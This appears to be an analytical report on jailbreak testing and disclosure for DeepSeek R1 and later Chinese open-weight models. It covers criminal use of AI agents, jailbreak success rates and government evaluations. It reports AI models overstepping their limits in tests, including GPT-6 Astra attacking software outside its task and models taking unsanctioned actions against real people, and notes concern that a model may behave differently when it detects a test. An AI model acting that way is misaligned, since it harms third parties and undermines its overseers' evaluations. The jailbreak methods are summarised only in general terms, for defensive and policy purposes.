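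- In early 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal with limited technical skills broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries with the help of several AI services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) attributes these findings to Amazon, which did not name the services. Independent researchers linked the tools to both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russian-speaking threat actor uses AI toolkits to breach 600+ Fortinet firewalls*.
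- In August 2026, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, as reported in Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). TeamT5 could not always identify the model, but it had obtained scripts and logs showing DeepSeek in use throughout some operations.

Unit 42, one of the January 2025 testers, reported the most detailed case (covered on 31 July in Poireault, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*). According to Unit 42, a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, an open-source program that lets a model use tools with little supervision, and gave it orders through the messaging app Telegram.

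In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent looked for installations of a popular workflow program with known flaws. It found 25,209 in China, sampled about 100 and probed about 40. It identified three as vulnerable but broke into none of them. The hacker is confirmed to have stolen data from three organisations and taken control of 11 other systems, all in separate campaigns run by hand.

DeepSeek may not have been the AI tool that helped the hacker most. The hacker had given OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, full access to folders of attack code. Unit 42 noted that these folders matched the successful campaigns, but could not confirm that the hacker had used Codex for them. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked prohibited requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the hacker.

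Unit 42 learned most of this because the agent accidentally exposed the hacker's entire working folder to the internet. Other hackers have presumably avoided exposing their files, and anyone running a downloaded model on a private server leaves no record with DeepSeek. Investigators also rarely find out why a criminal chose a particular model. The lack of a documented link to a published test is therefore only weak evidence that no link exists.

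These cases involve hacking, fraud, spam and propaganda. None involves biological weapons, the subject of the most alarming claim about DeepSeek.

### The case for restraint

Saying publicly that a model has weak safeguards tells malicious people which model to use. Dario Amodei's "no blocks" remark about bioweapons was a warning to policymakers, but it could also steer someone planning an attack toward the model. Testers who keep such findings private don't give attackers this help.

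Later evidence supports one premise of this argument, that attackers care about safeguards. Unit 42 thought the Zhuhai hacker had probably chosen DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a copy of the Bloomberg story, quotes TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, as saying that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". He adds that they also want Western models but find them much harder to misuse.

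However, a published verdict does harm only if attackers learn something from it that they would not have found out for themselves, and most of them seem to find out quickly. According to Check Point's *AI Security Report 2025* (2025), criminals test every new language model soon after its release. The Zhuhai hacker had set up or tried models from at least six companies besides DeepSeek, apparently to compare them.

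Publicity does not seem to have determined which model criminals chose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Eye DeepSeek, Alibaba LLMs for Malware Development* (2025) reports that Sergey Shykevich of Check Point told a conference in Vienna in early 2025 that Qwen received less media attention than DeepSeek, but criminals seemed to be experimenting with it most. If the headlines of January and February had steered criminals, DeepSeek should have been well ahead. Check Point also found that ChatGPT was still the most popular model among criminals, despite having stronger safeguards than R1. Shykevich gave no counts, so this is one company's impression, but it is the only direct evidence on the question.

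Attackers have other reasons to choose DeepSeek that do not depend on jailbreak tests. NDTV's article also mentions its low cost and the ease of customising it. TeamT5 had not recorded any attack that used Moonshot's Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. DeepSeek is also the local product in China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services.

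The argument for restraint is stronger for amateurs, who are less likely to test models systematically themselves. Amazon's case shows that they can do real damage. A lone amateur who had heard Amodei's podcast might try DeepSeek first, and no threat report would record why. Biological weapons would be the worst case, but R1's poor scores on Anthropic's pathogen tests suggest that such a person would have learned little from the model.

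Staying silent also does harm, because R1's legitimate users were the people least likely to have tested it themselves. A carmaker adding R1 to its vehicles may not think to ask it for malware, while a criminal needs only one useful answer and can keep asking until it comes. Businesses therefore probably learned more from a public verdict than criminals did. This argument does not justify publishing a new attack, a detailed weapons answer or a list of expert questions, which would help attackers much more than businesses.

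### What changed after the tests

Businesses may have learned something useful from the publications, but there is little evidence that they acted on it. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose steeply between January and September. The warnings may still have had some effect, because many of the people who downloaded the models may have added filters, and others may have decided against using them.

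Microsoft's content filter was on by default before Cisco published anything, so Cisco's result did not prompt that decision. The governments that restricted DeepSeek's app cited data protection and the company's Chinese ownership, and none of the bans described earlier relied on a jailbreak result. The private tests may have contributed to CAISI's September evaluation, since Anthropic had cited its own results when it asked for government testing. But the White House plan that led to the evaluation focused more on Chinese propaganda.

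DeepSeek's safety report, published with the *Nature* version of its paper in September 2025, is the most visible improvement. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on its models' safety risks. This achievement is narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI and Anthropic had published long safety reports for years without peer review.

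The report is franker than anything DeepSeek published in January. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company acknowledged that jailbreaks could make the model produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability could make those plans more practical. It also warned that others could remove a public model's protections by training it further.

Peer review is the documented cause of this frankness, though outside tests may also have encouraged it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek added information on safety in response to referees' comments. The safety section of DeepSeek's paper does not mention the tests by Cisco, KELA or Anthropic, but the referees may well have read about them, since the model was widely discussed that year.

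*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, called the safety evaluation very thorough but objected that it was "all static testing", while real attackers change their methods until something works. DeepSeek combined fixed questions with a fixed set of jailbreaks, whereas Cisco's program searched for an attack that worked on each request.

The report made it possible for companies running R1 to copy DeepSeek's safety filter with little work. DeepSeek printed the full instructions it gives V3 for reviewing risky conversations and explained that developers could adapt the standards to their needs. It also reported how much the filter reduced unsafe answers, which is better evidence for using one than a security vendor's advertisement.

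An improvement in the model itself is harder to find. R1-0528 came out in May, four months after the first tests, so DeepSeek had time to respond. CAISI rated it more secure than the original R1, but Anthropic and CAISI both still found its safeguards weak. Any response DeepSeek made had little effect on these results.

DeepSeek's own service may have improved more, judging by the company's later results with its filter on. Yet one of the filter's eleven standards forbids hacking advice, and in May 2026 the Zhuhai hacker was running attacks through DeepSeek's API. Either the filter does not cover the API or it failed to stop him. Unit 42 did not say which DeepSeek model he used.

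### Telling DeepSeek first

Coordinated disclosure, which often gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, works when the maker can write a patch and users will install it.

R1 does not meet these conditions, because DeepSeek cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded. Someone willing to replace an old copy would have to find out that a safer one existed, download hundreds of gigabytes and switch over, and someone who preferred the weaker safeguards would keep the old one. DeepSeek's other remedy, a filter, protects only the service that runs it.

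Waiting would also have left companies with one less warning while they were building R1 into their products. If Cisco had told DeepSeek on 31 January and waited 90 days, it would have published on 1 May, about four weeks before R1-0528 came out. During those three months, DeepSeek would have been preparing a fix that could not reach those companies.

DeepSeek could still have changed its app, its API and its next model. A private report might have helped more than a public one, because it can include details that are unsafe to publish. Cisco did not release its attack program, so DeepSeek could not use it to test R1-0528 before release.

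A tester could have told DeepSeek without delaying publication, by emailing it the full results and publishing the overall verdict the same day. This would have given DeepSeek a chance to improve the parts it still controlled, with no loss to the public. None of the six groups that published in January reported doing this.

A private report about jailbreaks might not have changed much. DeepSeek responded quickly to Wiz, but that repair was much simpler, and after four months of public criticism it released R1-0528 with safeguards that were still weak. Telling DeepSeek would probably have achieved little, but that is not a reason to avoid doing it.

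Publishers should wait longer before describing a new attack that works on many models, because other developers can protect their services in the meantime. The tester should tell every affected developer about such an attack, including DeepSeek.

Little had changed by 2026. Unit 42 shared what it knew about the Zhuhai hacker with OpenAI and the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance. It did not report telling DeepSeek, whose API the hacker was using and which could have closed his account.

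### Headlines about one country's model

Some critics said the alarming reports misled the public about a Chinese model. One reader of Cisco's post wrote that none of the problems was new to language models and that only the model's nationality was different this time. This understates R1's problems, since it did much worse than the Claude and o1 models in the same test. But the comment is fair about Llama 3.1 405B, which did almost as badly as R1, although Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models".

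The worst distortions came from people who repeated the figures. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an influential Washington think tank, said that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the harmful prompts, but 86% was the share on which Cisco's attacks had succeeded. CSIS seems to have made the same mistake with the 64% it gave for Google's Gemini.

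CSIS also stated that DeepSeek was "11 times more likely to be exploited by cybercriminals than other AI models". The number matches Enkrypt AI's finding that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful content, but that test compared R1 only with o1 and did not involve criminals. At the time, criminals were still using ChatGPT more than any other model. Both errors made DeepSeek look worse and its American rivals look better, in an article that went on to praise Western companies' more controlled approach.

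Other readers confused whether a model answers harmful requests with whether their own data is safe. A commenter under Cisco's post concluded that hackers had probably exploited the data of people who rushed to use R1, but Cisco had not tested data security. Another reader argued that R1 was more secure than o1 because people could run it on their own hardware. He was right about privacy, but running a model locally does not make it less likely to answer harmful requests.

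The publications were right that R1 was easy to jailbreak, as DeepSeek's own tests later confirmed for the model without a filter. The headlines misled people mainly about the alternatives. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers could choose R1 or a model such as Llama, but not o1. Choosing Llama 3.1 405B because of Cisco's 100% attack success rate against R1 would have given it almost no extra protection against the attacks Cisco had used.

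## Have later models been tested and reported in the same way?

Official testers have become much quicker since R1. CAISI took more than eight months to publish anything about R1, but in July 2026 it took a week to publish results for a new Chinese model. Testers still publish results on Chinese open-weight models without reporting that they told the developer first, and a model that DeepSeek released 15 months after R1 also resisted jailbreaks poorly.

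### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, again as an open-weight model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 11 May 2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI tested it with requests about CBRN weapons, cyber-attacks and terrorism. The model refused every request the testers made directly.

R1 and R1-0528 answered many plain requests in earlier tests. Those tests used different requests, so nobody can say exactly how much DeepSeek improved. But V4 Pro refused every request on some of the most dangerous subjects, which suggests the improvement is real.

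Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI tried three jailbreak methods, which took 15, 45 and 150 minutes of a tester's time and still succeeded 100%, 99.6% and 99.6% of the time. The lowest rate in any subject area was 98%. They did not report the number of requests, but one failure in about 250 attempts would produce 99.6%, so chance is unlikely to have affected the results much.

The quickest method was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on V4 Pro. A developer can guard against this by trying known jailbreaks on each new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its flagship model, says OpenAI did so with attacks from previous rounds of testing. DeepSeek either skipped this step or failed to fix what it found.

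The jailbroken model also lost little of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, according to Struppek and colleagues. A jailbreak that makes a model's answers worse is less dangerous than its success rate suggests. The researchers called the answers highly detailed but did not report asking specialists whether the weapons answers were correct, so their result does not measure uplift.

FAR.AI's stated policy is to tell developers about flaws they can patch and to share unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. The post does not say whether anyone contacted DeepSeek. DeepSeek can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, but Struppek and colleagues ran all their attacks through DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have added a filter. Telling DeepSeek about the old jailbreak would have added little, since it was already public. The team had more reason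 to report the other two methods, which it seems to have worked out itself. The post describes each method in general terms and prints none of the model's harmful answers.

CAISI published its own evaluation of V4 Pro on 1 May, ten days before FAR.AI. CAISI assessed the model's abilities and found that it was cheap, but did not cover its safeguards. A company that read only the official results would not have learned how easily the model could be jailbroken.

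The evaluation also checked DeepSeek's claims about the model. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models about two months older, but CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. To get this figure, CAISI gave each model an ability score *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, so that a model's odds of solving a task are *e* to the power (*θ* − *δ*). The ratio of two models' odds on the same task therefore depends only on the gap between their abilities. CAISI rescaled the scores so that a 400-point gap means ten times the odds. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high.

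CAISI again kept some of its benchmarks private, but said it had committed to the whole set in advance, so it could not have picked benchmarks because DeepSeek did badly on them.

### Official tests of Chinese models

CAISI began publishing regularly after its September 2025 evaluation. In December it reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI noted that the model had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 in its first month. Official testing therefore no longer depended on a model being famous.

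Three more publications followed in July 2026:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company Z.ai.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro with those of closed models. AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.
- UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint test of Moonshot's next big model.

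| Model | Released | Publisher | Published | Delay | Safeguards tested? | Kept private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | CAISI | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | No | Nothing stated |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | 1 May 2026 | A month at most | No | Two benchmarks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | FAR.AI | 11 May 2026 | Six weeks at most | Yes | Requests and harmful answers |
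| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | CAISI | Dated 8 July 2026 | 22 days | Yes | Misuse requests on hacking and biology |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | June and April 2026 | AISI | Mid-July 2026 | About one and three months | Only in passing | 2025 results for individual models |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Only for hacking | Some benchmarks |

None of these publications mentions notifying the developer in advance. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 quotes Z.ai's claims about the model, but those came from the company's website.

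The 22-day figure for GLM-5.2 may be too low. The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's stock-market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished the public version at least nine days after the cover date.

### How GLM-5.2 compares with R1

The GLM-5.2 report is the best evidence that R1's results do not apply to every Chinese open-weight model. CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, then tried 30 public jailbreaks and scored the model against the most effective one. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. The year before, R1-0528 had answered 94% of malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak.

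With only 30 requests, even a model that refused every one could have a true failure rate of up to about 12%, using the same 95% interval as for Cisco's test. The difference from 94% is still far too large to be due to chance. It might partly reflect the choice of jailbreaks, because Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to resist public ones. CAISI's separate tests of agent hijacking used both public attacks and an automated system that searches for new attacks on each model. None of the 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but the automated system eventually succeeded. It took longer than it did with the other open-weight models, but not as long as with the closed American ones.

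The model was much less cautious when a request did not sound malicious. It never refused on ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on known software flaws. Security professionals do such work legitimately, so these requests are harder for a developer to handle than openly criminal ones.

CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI did not publish the questions or say how many there were. It measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, "not accuracy". This gave the public an official result on the subject of Dario Amodei's warning, 17 months later and for a different model. Like Anthropic's count of refusals, the result did not measure uplift.

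CAISI explained its comparison better than it had in 2025. It tested the American models with the filters that the public gets, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no added filters, as they would run for someone who had downloaded them. CAISI warned that tests through the developers' services might give different results. It also called its figures a lower bound on misuse, because people can remove the refusals from a downloaded model. GLM-5.2's good score is therefore better evidence of how Z.ai trained it than of what a determined attacker could do with it.

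CAISI chose only Chinese models as the subjects of these reports. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss appears in the report on Kimi K2 Thinking only as a comparison, and the American models in the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests were all closed. Eric Hartford's complaint that CAISI should compare open models with other open models still has some merit.

### The week before Kimi K3's weights came out

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. This gave outsiders up to 11 days to test the model while Moonshot could still decide not to release them. R1's testers had no such period because DeepSeek released R1's weights the day it launched the model.

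UK AISI and CAISI published their results with four days left. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks about flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best models achieved on about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

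Neither institute reported sending Moonshot the results early or asking it to wait. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. The institutes had little reason to object, since much stronger closed models were already on sale. The same 11 days would matter far more for an open-weight model that was stronger than any other model.

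Working quickly limited the assessment. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark. They labelled the assessment preliminary and updated it on 12 August. Their short, qualified report is close to what companies lacked when R1 came out.

### Tests that AISI kept to itself

AISI's July study found that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind closed models at hacking. That gap was smaller than the 6 to 10 months AISI had "measured in internal evaluations" of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI probably tested R1 in those evaluations, because R1 came out in January 2025 and was the best-known open-weight model of that period. AISI did not name the models in those evaluations, and it described the July study as its first public analysis of the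 gap.

If R1 was among the models AISI tested, the British government had its own measurements while security companies and Anthropic were supplying most of the public evidence. AISI may have had good reasons not to publish them, since hacking results can help attackers choose tools. But in 2026 it published much the same kind of result for stronger models, including averages, costs and the types of task.

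Cost also helps explain why hackers like DeepSeek. A long simulated attack cost AISI roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks but did worse in the long simulations. It refused a few tasks, mostly in one specialism, but this barely slowed the testers.

### Closed models and the developer's permission

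The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so an outside tester needs the developer's help to try the model before release or without filters.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a simulated attack on other people's software, outside the limits of its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI's main reservation was that the model might have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation.

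OpenAI's system card, published on the day of the release, described outside tests in which the model had attempted such attacks, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the launch announcement left them out. The news publication Transformer reported AISI's finding from the card. AISI published its own post on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

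OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion from AISI. It said in the system card that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and in the launch announcement that Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never had. Both sets of figures could be right, since the tests differed. AISI had built its simulation around the kind of situation in which models had recently caused real incidents. Outsiders could settle a disagreement like this about R1 by downloading the model and running their own test, but they can't do that with Astra because OpenAI decides who gets it without its filters.

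The terms under which OpenAI gave AISI access do not seem to be public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could have delayed or vetoed the September post. Jack Clark had told Congress that Anthropic decided whether and when to release results from the American institute's tests of its models. If OpenAI has similar terms with AISI, it chose to allow an unflattering report. If it does not, it could still refuse to give AISI its next model, since AISI describes these collaborations as voluntary. But OpenAI would lose something by refusing, because it cites outside testing as evidence that its models are safe.

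AISI's next test shows that disclosure can be orderly when a developer and a government cooperate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, again with the model's safeguards disabled. AISI published the result on 1 December, alongside advice for organisations from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design.

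OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of the model, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from the Turkish state broadcaster's TRT Haber. The Prime Minister saw the findings before the public did. Despite its early access, AISI published its warning two weeks after OpenAI put the model on sale.

Tests of closed models have also led to accidents. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that models in one of its hacking tests, which had live internet access, had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of this happened, to remove what the models had left behind and notify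 the users they had contacted. OpenAI published its own account of the test. AISI could warn the people affected because it had records of who they were, whereas a tester who finds that R1 or V4 Pro is easy to jailbreak has no list of people to notify.

Closed models are not immune to jailbreaks either. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems.

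### Cooperation between governments

The joint report on Kimi K3 came from a partnership between Britain and the United States, which agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together and share what they learned. The joint tests they published later that year were of closed American models, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model they tested together. Britain also announced agreements with the Australian institute in May 2026 and with Germany in June, both in broad terms.

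A larger group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, brings together government AI institutes from several countries. In July 2025 it ran a joint exercise testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks. In February 2026, according to NIST, it published a list of key practices and open questions in testing, and it met in Seoul to continue that work. AISI posted its account of the Seoul meeting on 23 July, the same day as the Kimi K3 assessment, but only the assessment contained findings about a named open-weight model.

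Agreed methods would have made the testers' figures for R1 easier to compare. But the network's announcements cover how to measure a model and set no rules for publishing results or for who should contact the developer of a model that anyone can download. China was not a founding member, although Chinese companies made all the open-weight models in the table above.

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Neither government seems to have said that the channel covers test results, and it is unclear whether they had used it by December. An incident usually means something that has already happened, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's network, so finding weak safeguards in a downloadable model might not qualify until someone used the model to do damage. All the tests of Chinese models described here were published before the channel existed,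 so they don't show whether US officials would have sent such findings to Beijing before publishing them.
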